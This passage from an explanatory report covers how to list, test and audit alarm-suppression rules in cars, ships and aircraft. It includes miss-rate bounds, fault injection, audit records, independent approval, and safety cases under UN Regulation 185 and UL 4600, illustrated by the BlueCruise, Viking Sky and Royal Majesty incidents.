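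Even that limit differs from a miss rate, which is the share of real alarms that a filter suppresses. Suppose a ship has 10,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and a filter suppresses 5,000, including 50 real ones. Only 1% of the suppressed alarms are real, but the filter has hidden half of the real alarms. A supplier should therefore report its filter's miss rate separately for each type of critical alarm.

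*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot failures, sets separate limits for false alarms and misses, and counts an alarm that comes after the failure as a miss. Without that rule, a filter that waits for more evidence could appear accurate while leaving nobody time to respond.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) explains that several methods can cap the miss rate. One is to run the filter on recorded emergencies that it was not trained on, and set the threshold low enough to catch them. These methods generally assume that future emergencies will resemble the recorded ones, which may stop being true after a refit or on a new route.

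Testing an alarm filter requires many recorded emergencies. If a filter catches all of 299 independent recorded cases, its designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. For a limit of 0.1%, the designer needs 2,995 cases. Common nuisance alarms, such as those from a refrigerator door, could provide that much data, but no shipping company has thousands of recordings of engines about to lose oil pressure in a storm. Simulated cases can fill some of the gap, but the guarantee then covers only emergencies like those simulated.

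## How to test and audit the rules

Companies rarely have enough recorded emergencies to prove a suppression rule safe just by counting the ones it missed. They have to combine several kinds of test, and they have to keep checking the rules in service because somebody may change a threshold after the tests end.

As of 2026, no single standard covers the whole procedure for cars, trains, aircraft and ships, but most of the steps are established practice somewhere. Process plants put time limits on shelved alarms, aircraft makers look for single failures that could disable both a system and its alert, and Uber ran the data from its fatal crash through newer software. A company that wants to combine these methods should start by listing its rules.

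### Listing every rule

The list should include every rule that can delay, hide or withhold an alert, even if nobody thinks of it as suppression. Examples include Ford's 0.2-second glance and the zero setting on the Royal Majesty's depth alarm. Engineers can find many rules by searching the software for timers and thresholds, but they will find others, such as an alarm that an installer never connected, only by inspecting the vehicle.

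Each entry needs to state a hazard, a reason, an owner and an expiry date. The entry below is an invented example for a ship like the Viking Sky, where rolling makes the oil-level reading dip briefly.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Hold back generator 4's low-oil-level alarm until the reading has been low for 60 seconds |
| Applies when | The ship is rolling more than 5° |
| Hazard | The oil pump draws in air and the engine stops |
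| Reason | Oil moving in the tank causes brief low readings |
| Exception | The alarm sounds at once on the second low reading within four hours |
| Remaining protection | Low-pressure alarm and automatic shutdown, perhaps only minutes apart |
| Time needed to respond | About an hour to refill the tanks |
| Owner | Chief engineer |
| Approver | Safety manager ashore |
| Expiry | End of the voyage, or 14 days if sooner |

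The exception is there because of the Viking Sky incident, in which Generator 4's four low-level alarms between 05:02 and 09:04 each cleared within a minute. A plain 60-second delay would have suppressed all of them. With the exception, the alarm would have sounded at 07:04, more than six and a half hours before the first engine stopped.

When a rule expires, its owner has to justify it again, or the alarm returns. The FAA's temporary inhibit at Guam lasted two and a half years. Some rules should not lapse automatically, however. If a car's braking delay suddenly ended, the car might start braking for no reason. For such rules, passing the expiry date should instead block the next software release until somebody renews or replaces the rule.

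Some systems have no explicit rules to list. In October 2026, Japan raised this kind of problem with the UN working group on automated driving, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper concerns "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task and engineers have little insight into its decisions. For such a system, a company can list the hazards instead and measure how often and how late the system gives an alert for each one.

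### Checking rules in combination

A vehicle with 40 suppression rules has 780 pairs of rules, 9,880 groups of three, and more than a trillion combinations in all. Testing every combination is impossible, so it is better for the test team to work backwards from each hazard. The team lists every alert and automatic action that could prevent the harm, then marks which rules can block each one. If rules that together block all of them can apply at the same time, the design needs to change.

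This exercise would have listed three of Ford's rules together for the case of a stopped car on a fast highway. Adaptive cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, emergency braking needed the highest confidence level, and a brief glance at the road restarted the driver's timer. Separate teams could easily have approved each rule without seeing the others.

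The team should also look for causes that remove several protections at once, such as fog or a master who turns off the watch alarm and sends the lookout away.

### Sensor faults and past incidents

In fault injection, testers deliberately give the system a bad signal. They can cut the signal, freeze it at its last value, or make it drift slowly away from the true value. Drift is often the hardest to detect because every reading looks plausible. On the Royal Majesty, testers could have unplugged the GPS antenna during a sea trial and waited a few hours while checking the ship's position by other means. The tester should stand where the officer normally stands, because an alert that sounds in another room does not reach the officer.

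Testers should also check inhibits with a false state signal. If the software blocks an oil-pressure alert when the engine is off, they should send it an "engine off" signal while the engine is running, and then lower the oil pressure. The software should detect the contradiction from a second source, such as engine speed, and restore the alert.

Replaying past incidents shows when the current rules would have raised an alert, but it is less reliable for predicting what would have happened next. If a new rule alerts a driver three seconds earlier, the driver may look up and brake. The rest of the recording then no longer applies, and testers have to simulate what follows. Engineers may also adjust a rule until it works on every well-known accident, so an independent tester should withhold some incidents from them until the design is final.

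### Alarm floods and unanswered alerts

To test the rules against an alarm flood, a team can replay the Viking Sky's thousand alarms in ten seconds on a copy of a control-room system and time how long an engineer takes to find the cause. To test a remote operations centre, the team can raise the number of requests per minute until cars wait longer than their time limits allow. This shows the load at which the centre fails, which is more useful to know than whether it copes with a normal evening.

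To test an unanswered alert, testers leave the alert and controls untouched, time each stage until the final automatic action, and compare the total with the time the hazard allows. They should repeat the test with more complicated failures, such as when somebody presses the acknowledge button but does nothing else, or when the backup officer's telephone has no signal. If the last step is a controlled stop, the test should continue until the vehicle has stopped somewhere acceptable.

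### Real operators at realistic workload

These tests should use the people who do the job, at their normal hours and with their usual other tasks. Hazards should also be rare. In the experiments the NTSB reviewed after the BlueCruise crashes, people missed obvious hazards much more often when only 1% of scenes contained one. A test in which half the alerts are real will therefore make operators seem better at spotting hazards than they are.

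Testing operators with a realistic share of false alerts takes time. If one alert in 100 is real, an operator has to deal with about 1,000 alerts to produce ten responses to real ones. A company can save time by inserting occasional test alerts into ordinary shifts, as long as a supervisor can cancel them when a real emergency begins. The company should count an alert as answered only if the operator took the right action in time.

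### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system misses a fraction *m* of critical hazards. The probability that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no misses in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were higher than the bound, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

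This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the hazards the vehicle will meet, that the testers notice every miss, and that nobody changes the system. Independence is often the weakest assumption. A team might create 3,000 trials by making 100 small variations of each of 30 recorded incidents. If the variations of each incident always succeed or fail together, the team effectively has only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. The same formula gives about 14% for a test in which 20 operators all respond correctly.

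A single miss in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630. The company cannot then fix the fault, rerun the failed trial and report zero misses, because the fix may have caused new misses elsewhere. It has to run a new set of trials on the new version.

The second calculation estimates how many needed alerts the rules may have suppressed. Suppose a ship's system suppressed 10,000 alerts last month, and reviewers check a random 300 and find none that the crew needed. Each needed alert had a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so if there were *K* of them, the probability that the sample contained none was about 0.97ᴷ. This probability falls to 5% when *K* is about 98, so up to about 1% of the suppressed alerts, or roughly 100, may have been needed.

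The bound depends on a random sample, a complete log, and reviewers who recognise a needed alert when they see one. If they recognise only half of the needed alerts, the bound doubles to about 200. Reviewers are more likely to recognise one if they do not know how the voyage ended, because most ignored hazards do no harm and a safe arrival makes the missing alert look unnecessary. The result also applies only to that month's alerts, since a storm or a refit could make the next month very different.

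A bound of 100 may be acceptable for refrigerator-door alerts but not for fire alerts. If only 20 of the 10,000 alerts concerned fire, the sample would have a 54% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers should therefore read every suppressed alert of a critical type and sample the others.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor needs to follow each alert from the sensor to the person who dealt with it.

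| Stage | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Generated | 12,000 |
| Withheld under a listed rule | 10,000 |
| Delivered to a person | 1,940 |
| Answered in time | 1,850 |

A broken loudspeaker, a lost connection or a rule that nobody listed may explain the 60 alerts that were neither withheld nor delivered. The 90 that arrived but got no timely answer are more likely due to workload or a poor escalation sequence. An auditor who received only the log of delivered alerts would not know about the 60 or the 10,000 withheld.

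Even this table leaves out disabled alarms, which generate nothing. The auditor needs a record of every disabled function, with its start and end times, and raw sensor data to work out what should have sounded. Each threshold change needs a record of the old and new values, the time, the reason, and who made and approved it. The Viking Sky's alarm system recorded none of this. An alarm system should send these records somewhere the crew cannot edit them.

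The auditor should then compare when the changes were made with when the company missed its targets for fuel, delay and service. Suppose that in one year a shipping company made 12 changes that reduced alerts, and eight of them fell in the 13 weeks when it missed its punctuality target. If the changes had been spread randomly over the year, the chance of eight or more falling in those weeks would have been about 0.3%.

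That pattern is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a commercial motive. Bad weather both delays ships and causes nuisance alarms, so an honest engineer might raise a threshold in those same weeks. The auditor can check whether nuisance alarms had increased before each change, and whether anyone lowered the thresholds again when the weather improved. Weather is a poor explanation if the thresholds only move in the direction that saves money.

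### Who may approve a change

The engineer who knows a machine best should be able to propose a rule change but should not approve it if their pay or promotion depends on fuel use or punctuality. The approver should report to someone outside the operating department, have the technical knowledge to challenge the proposal, and be able to refuse it without the operations manager overruling them.

A ship's crew cannot always wait for an office ashore to approve a suppression. If a broken sensor triggers an alarm every minute at three in the morning, the chief engineer should be able to silence it until the end of the watch. Extending the suppression beyond that would require the approver's consent. The system would automatically report the suppression ashore, which would also have been a suitable remedy for the Solong's watch alarm.

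Formal independence can be weak in practice. The person who accepted Boeing's plan to leave the disagreement alert broken until 2020 was a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA. At Guam, the approver was a government office with no fuel bill or profit to protect, and it still accepted an inhibit that covered nearly the whole area. An approver therefore needs good evidence as well as independence. Recording refusals also helps, because an approver who has granted 200 requests and refused none may not be reviewing them carefully.

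A safety manager judged only on accidents may refuse every suppression, because nobody blames the manager when an overloaded crew misses an alarm. Whoever approves suppressions should therefore also be accountable for the number of alarms the crew receives.

Software updates need the same control, because a retrained AI model may start alerting people later than before even though nobody has changed a threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that carmakers manage AI through organisational processes such as change control and monitoring, without new approval for each model update. For alerts, that would be reasonable only if the carmaker repeated its missed-alert tests after every update.

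### Data missing after the BlueCruise crashes

The Ford investigations show how hard it is to audit alerts that cars are not required to record. According to the NTSB, one set of data that the San Antonio car transmitted covered changes of driving mode, hands-off alerts and speed, but it ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. It therefore missed the driver's last two alerts, which came within 30 seconds of the impact. Ford's data programmes also did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening. The board concluded that critical information remained inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers.

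In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for two changes to data rules for new cars with Level 2 automation. Recommendation H-26-2 would require each car to notify its manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer has to report to NHTSA. H-26-3 would require the car's event data recorder to store, at a minimum:

- whether the automation was available
- whether it was on, and whether the car had refused to turn it on
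- the alerts given to the driver
- faults in the automation, driver monitoring, collision warning, emergency braking and lane-keeping systems

These changes would settle many basic disputes after a crash, such as whether a driver ignored an alert or never received one, and whether emergency braking failed or simply did not react.

The list covers alerts that the car gave but does not specifically mention alerts that it withheld, which leaves a gap for auditing suppression. In the last five seconds at San Antonio, the car gave no alert because each short glance restarted the timer. A recorder that stored only alerts would show nothing for those seconds, and an investigator would also need the gaze data and the timer state to understand why. An event data recorder also saves data only around a crash, so it cannot show how often the same thing happens on journeys that end safely.

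In 2017, the NTSB first asked the Department of Transportation to define what data cars should record, and NHTSA to require carmakers to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB closed those requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with recommendations that don't include mileage reporting. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether a system with more reported crashes is more dangerous or is just used over more miles.

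### Safety management under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 cover driverless and Level 3 cars. Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

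A safety management system is the set of people and procedures a manufacturer uses to find and control risks. UN News reported that the rules require it to cover the automated driving system's whole life and undergo audits. For alerts, an auditor could ask who owns each threshold and whether reports of late warnings reach the engineers who set it. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would check that the company's safety policy covers governance and includes evidence of commitment to safety. The authority would also focus on the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety, and those people should include anyone who approves an alert change.

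A good policy can still produce a bad threshold, so auditors have to examine individual decisions. It is unclear how closely they will do so. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' lobby group, complained that an early 2026 draft did not specify how often audits should happen or clearly state the qualifications auditors need. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain reported in September that Regulation 185 had no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements.

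### The safety case

The rules centre on the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For a takeover request, the claim might be that a car always gives enough notice before its motorway exit. The argument would be that the map contains every exit and that the car, at top speed, issues the request at least 520 metres ahead. The evidence might include map checks, simulated exits and track tests. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the case, for instance by asking what happens if the exit has moved since the last map update.

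The system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because no single method is enough. According to Inside Global Tech, either a government approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, depending on the country. Under the draft, authorities could also demand demonstrations or more tests, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation noted that confirmatory testing was optional for each country.

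These two rules do not cover BlueCruise and other partial automation. UN Regulation No. 171 has sections on validating such systems and monitoring them in use.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring matters because a safety case is partly a prediction. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends that monitoring give an early indication when a car stops behaving like the system that passed its assessment. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, the draft UN rules had three levels of reporting. Manufacturers would notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant events, and report wider trends periodically.

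A reporting threshold involves the same trade-off as an alarm threshold. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a test based on "medical attention" could include somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. But if only crashes count, a dangerous suppression rule may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

Near misses can provide evidence before a crash happens. European Commission researchers tested two possible indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At separating crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer could test a rule directly by counting how often such an indicator entered its danger range while the rule was withholding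 an alert.

Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include whether the car had issued a takeover request, begun a fallback or used remote assistance, along with the miles driven under automation. The reports would be much more useful for auditing suppression if they also listed any alert withheld in the minute before the crash.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety case and sets no universal pass mark. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the case should address, which makes it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient subject without explaining why. It also calls for an independent assessment.

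A safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a limit, can test whether a safety case's claim about alerts is still true. Suppose a company claims that at least 99% of urgent requests for remote help get an answer within ten seconds. It would measure this share every week during operation. If the share fell to 95% during a power cut, the claim would be false, and the company would have to revise the system or the safety case, even if nobody had been injured.

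### Whether a safety case is enough

The main argument for safety cases is that fixed tests cover only the situations their writers chose. Ford's emergency braking did well in published tests at up to about 50 mph, but the fatal crashes happened at more than 70. A safety case can cover the whole range of speeds, as well as unusual designs that no standard test fits. The same argument applies to IMO's goal-based code for autonomous ships.

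The objection is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the tests and the evidence. Suppose a system misses 1% of critical hazards. A campaign of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of producing no misses, which would appear to show a miss rate below 1%. If the manufacturer runs ten such campaigns, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will produce no misses. By submitting only that campaign, the manufacturer could mislead the assessor with accurate data. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers can usually find a reason to exclude an unsuccessful campaign.

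Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It asked for independent assessment if NHTSA adopts them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts that an independent perspective can help but wants to allow in-house reviewers who are organisationally separate. It argues that outside review of every case would expose trade secrets and require more reviewers than are available, and that no country yet has the technical capacity for assessments as deep as those described in the draft.

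The shortage is a serious practical problem, but it is a weak reason to let the company choose all the evidence. An outside reviewer who sees only a polished document may learn less than an internal one with access to the raw data. Outside reviewers may also depend on the manufacturer for future work. Most importantly, the reviewer should be able to see every test the company ran and choose some new ones.

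Registering each test before it starts would prevent the ten-campaign problem, because the assessor would know about the other nine. Regulators can also limit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios. A separate European Union rule, published on EUR-Lex, sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use to assess automated driving. But fixed scenarios can encourage companies to design for the test, so the assessor should add some that the company has not seen.

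The carmakers' group worries that safety-case documents could be used against manufacturers in American lawsuits, and it wants protection for internal safety analyses. Engineers may write more candidly about a missed alert if the document cannot be used in court, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. A reasonable compromise would protect the engineers' analysis but keep the alert logs and change records available.

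US policy was unsettled in late 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA was taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover safety cases and remote assistance. In January 2026, Brooks (2026) testified to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety and criticised a draft bill that would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

A safety case is a good way to organise the argument, but it also needs evidence selected by someone other than the manufacturer. For suppression rules, some of that evidence is quick to gather. An assessor could draw 300 withheld alerts at random from the company's full log. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person 25 hours.
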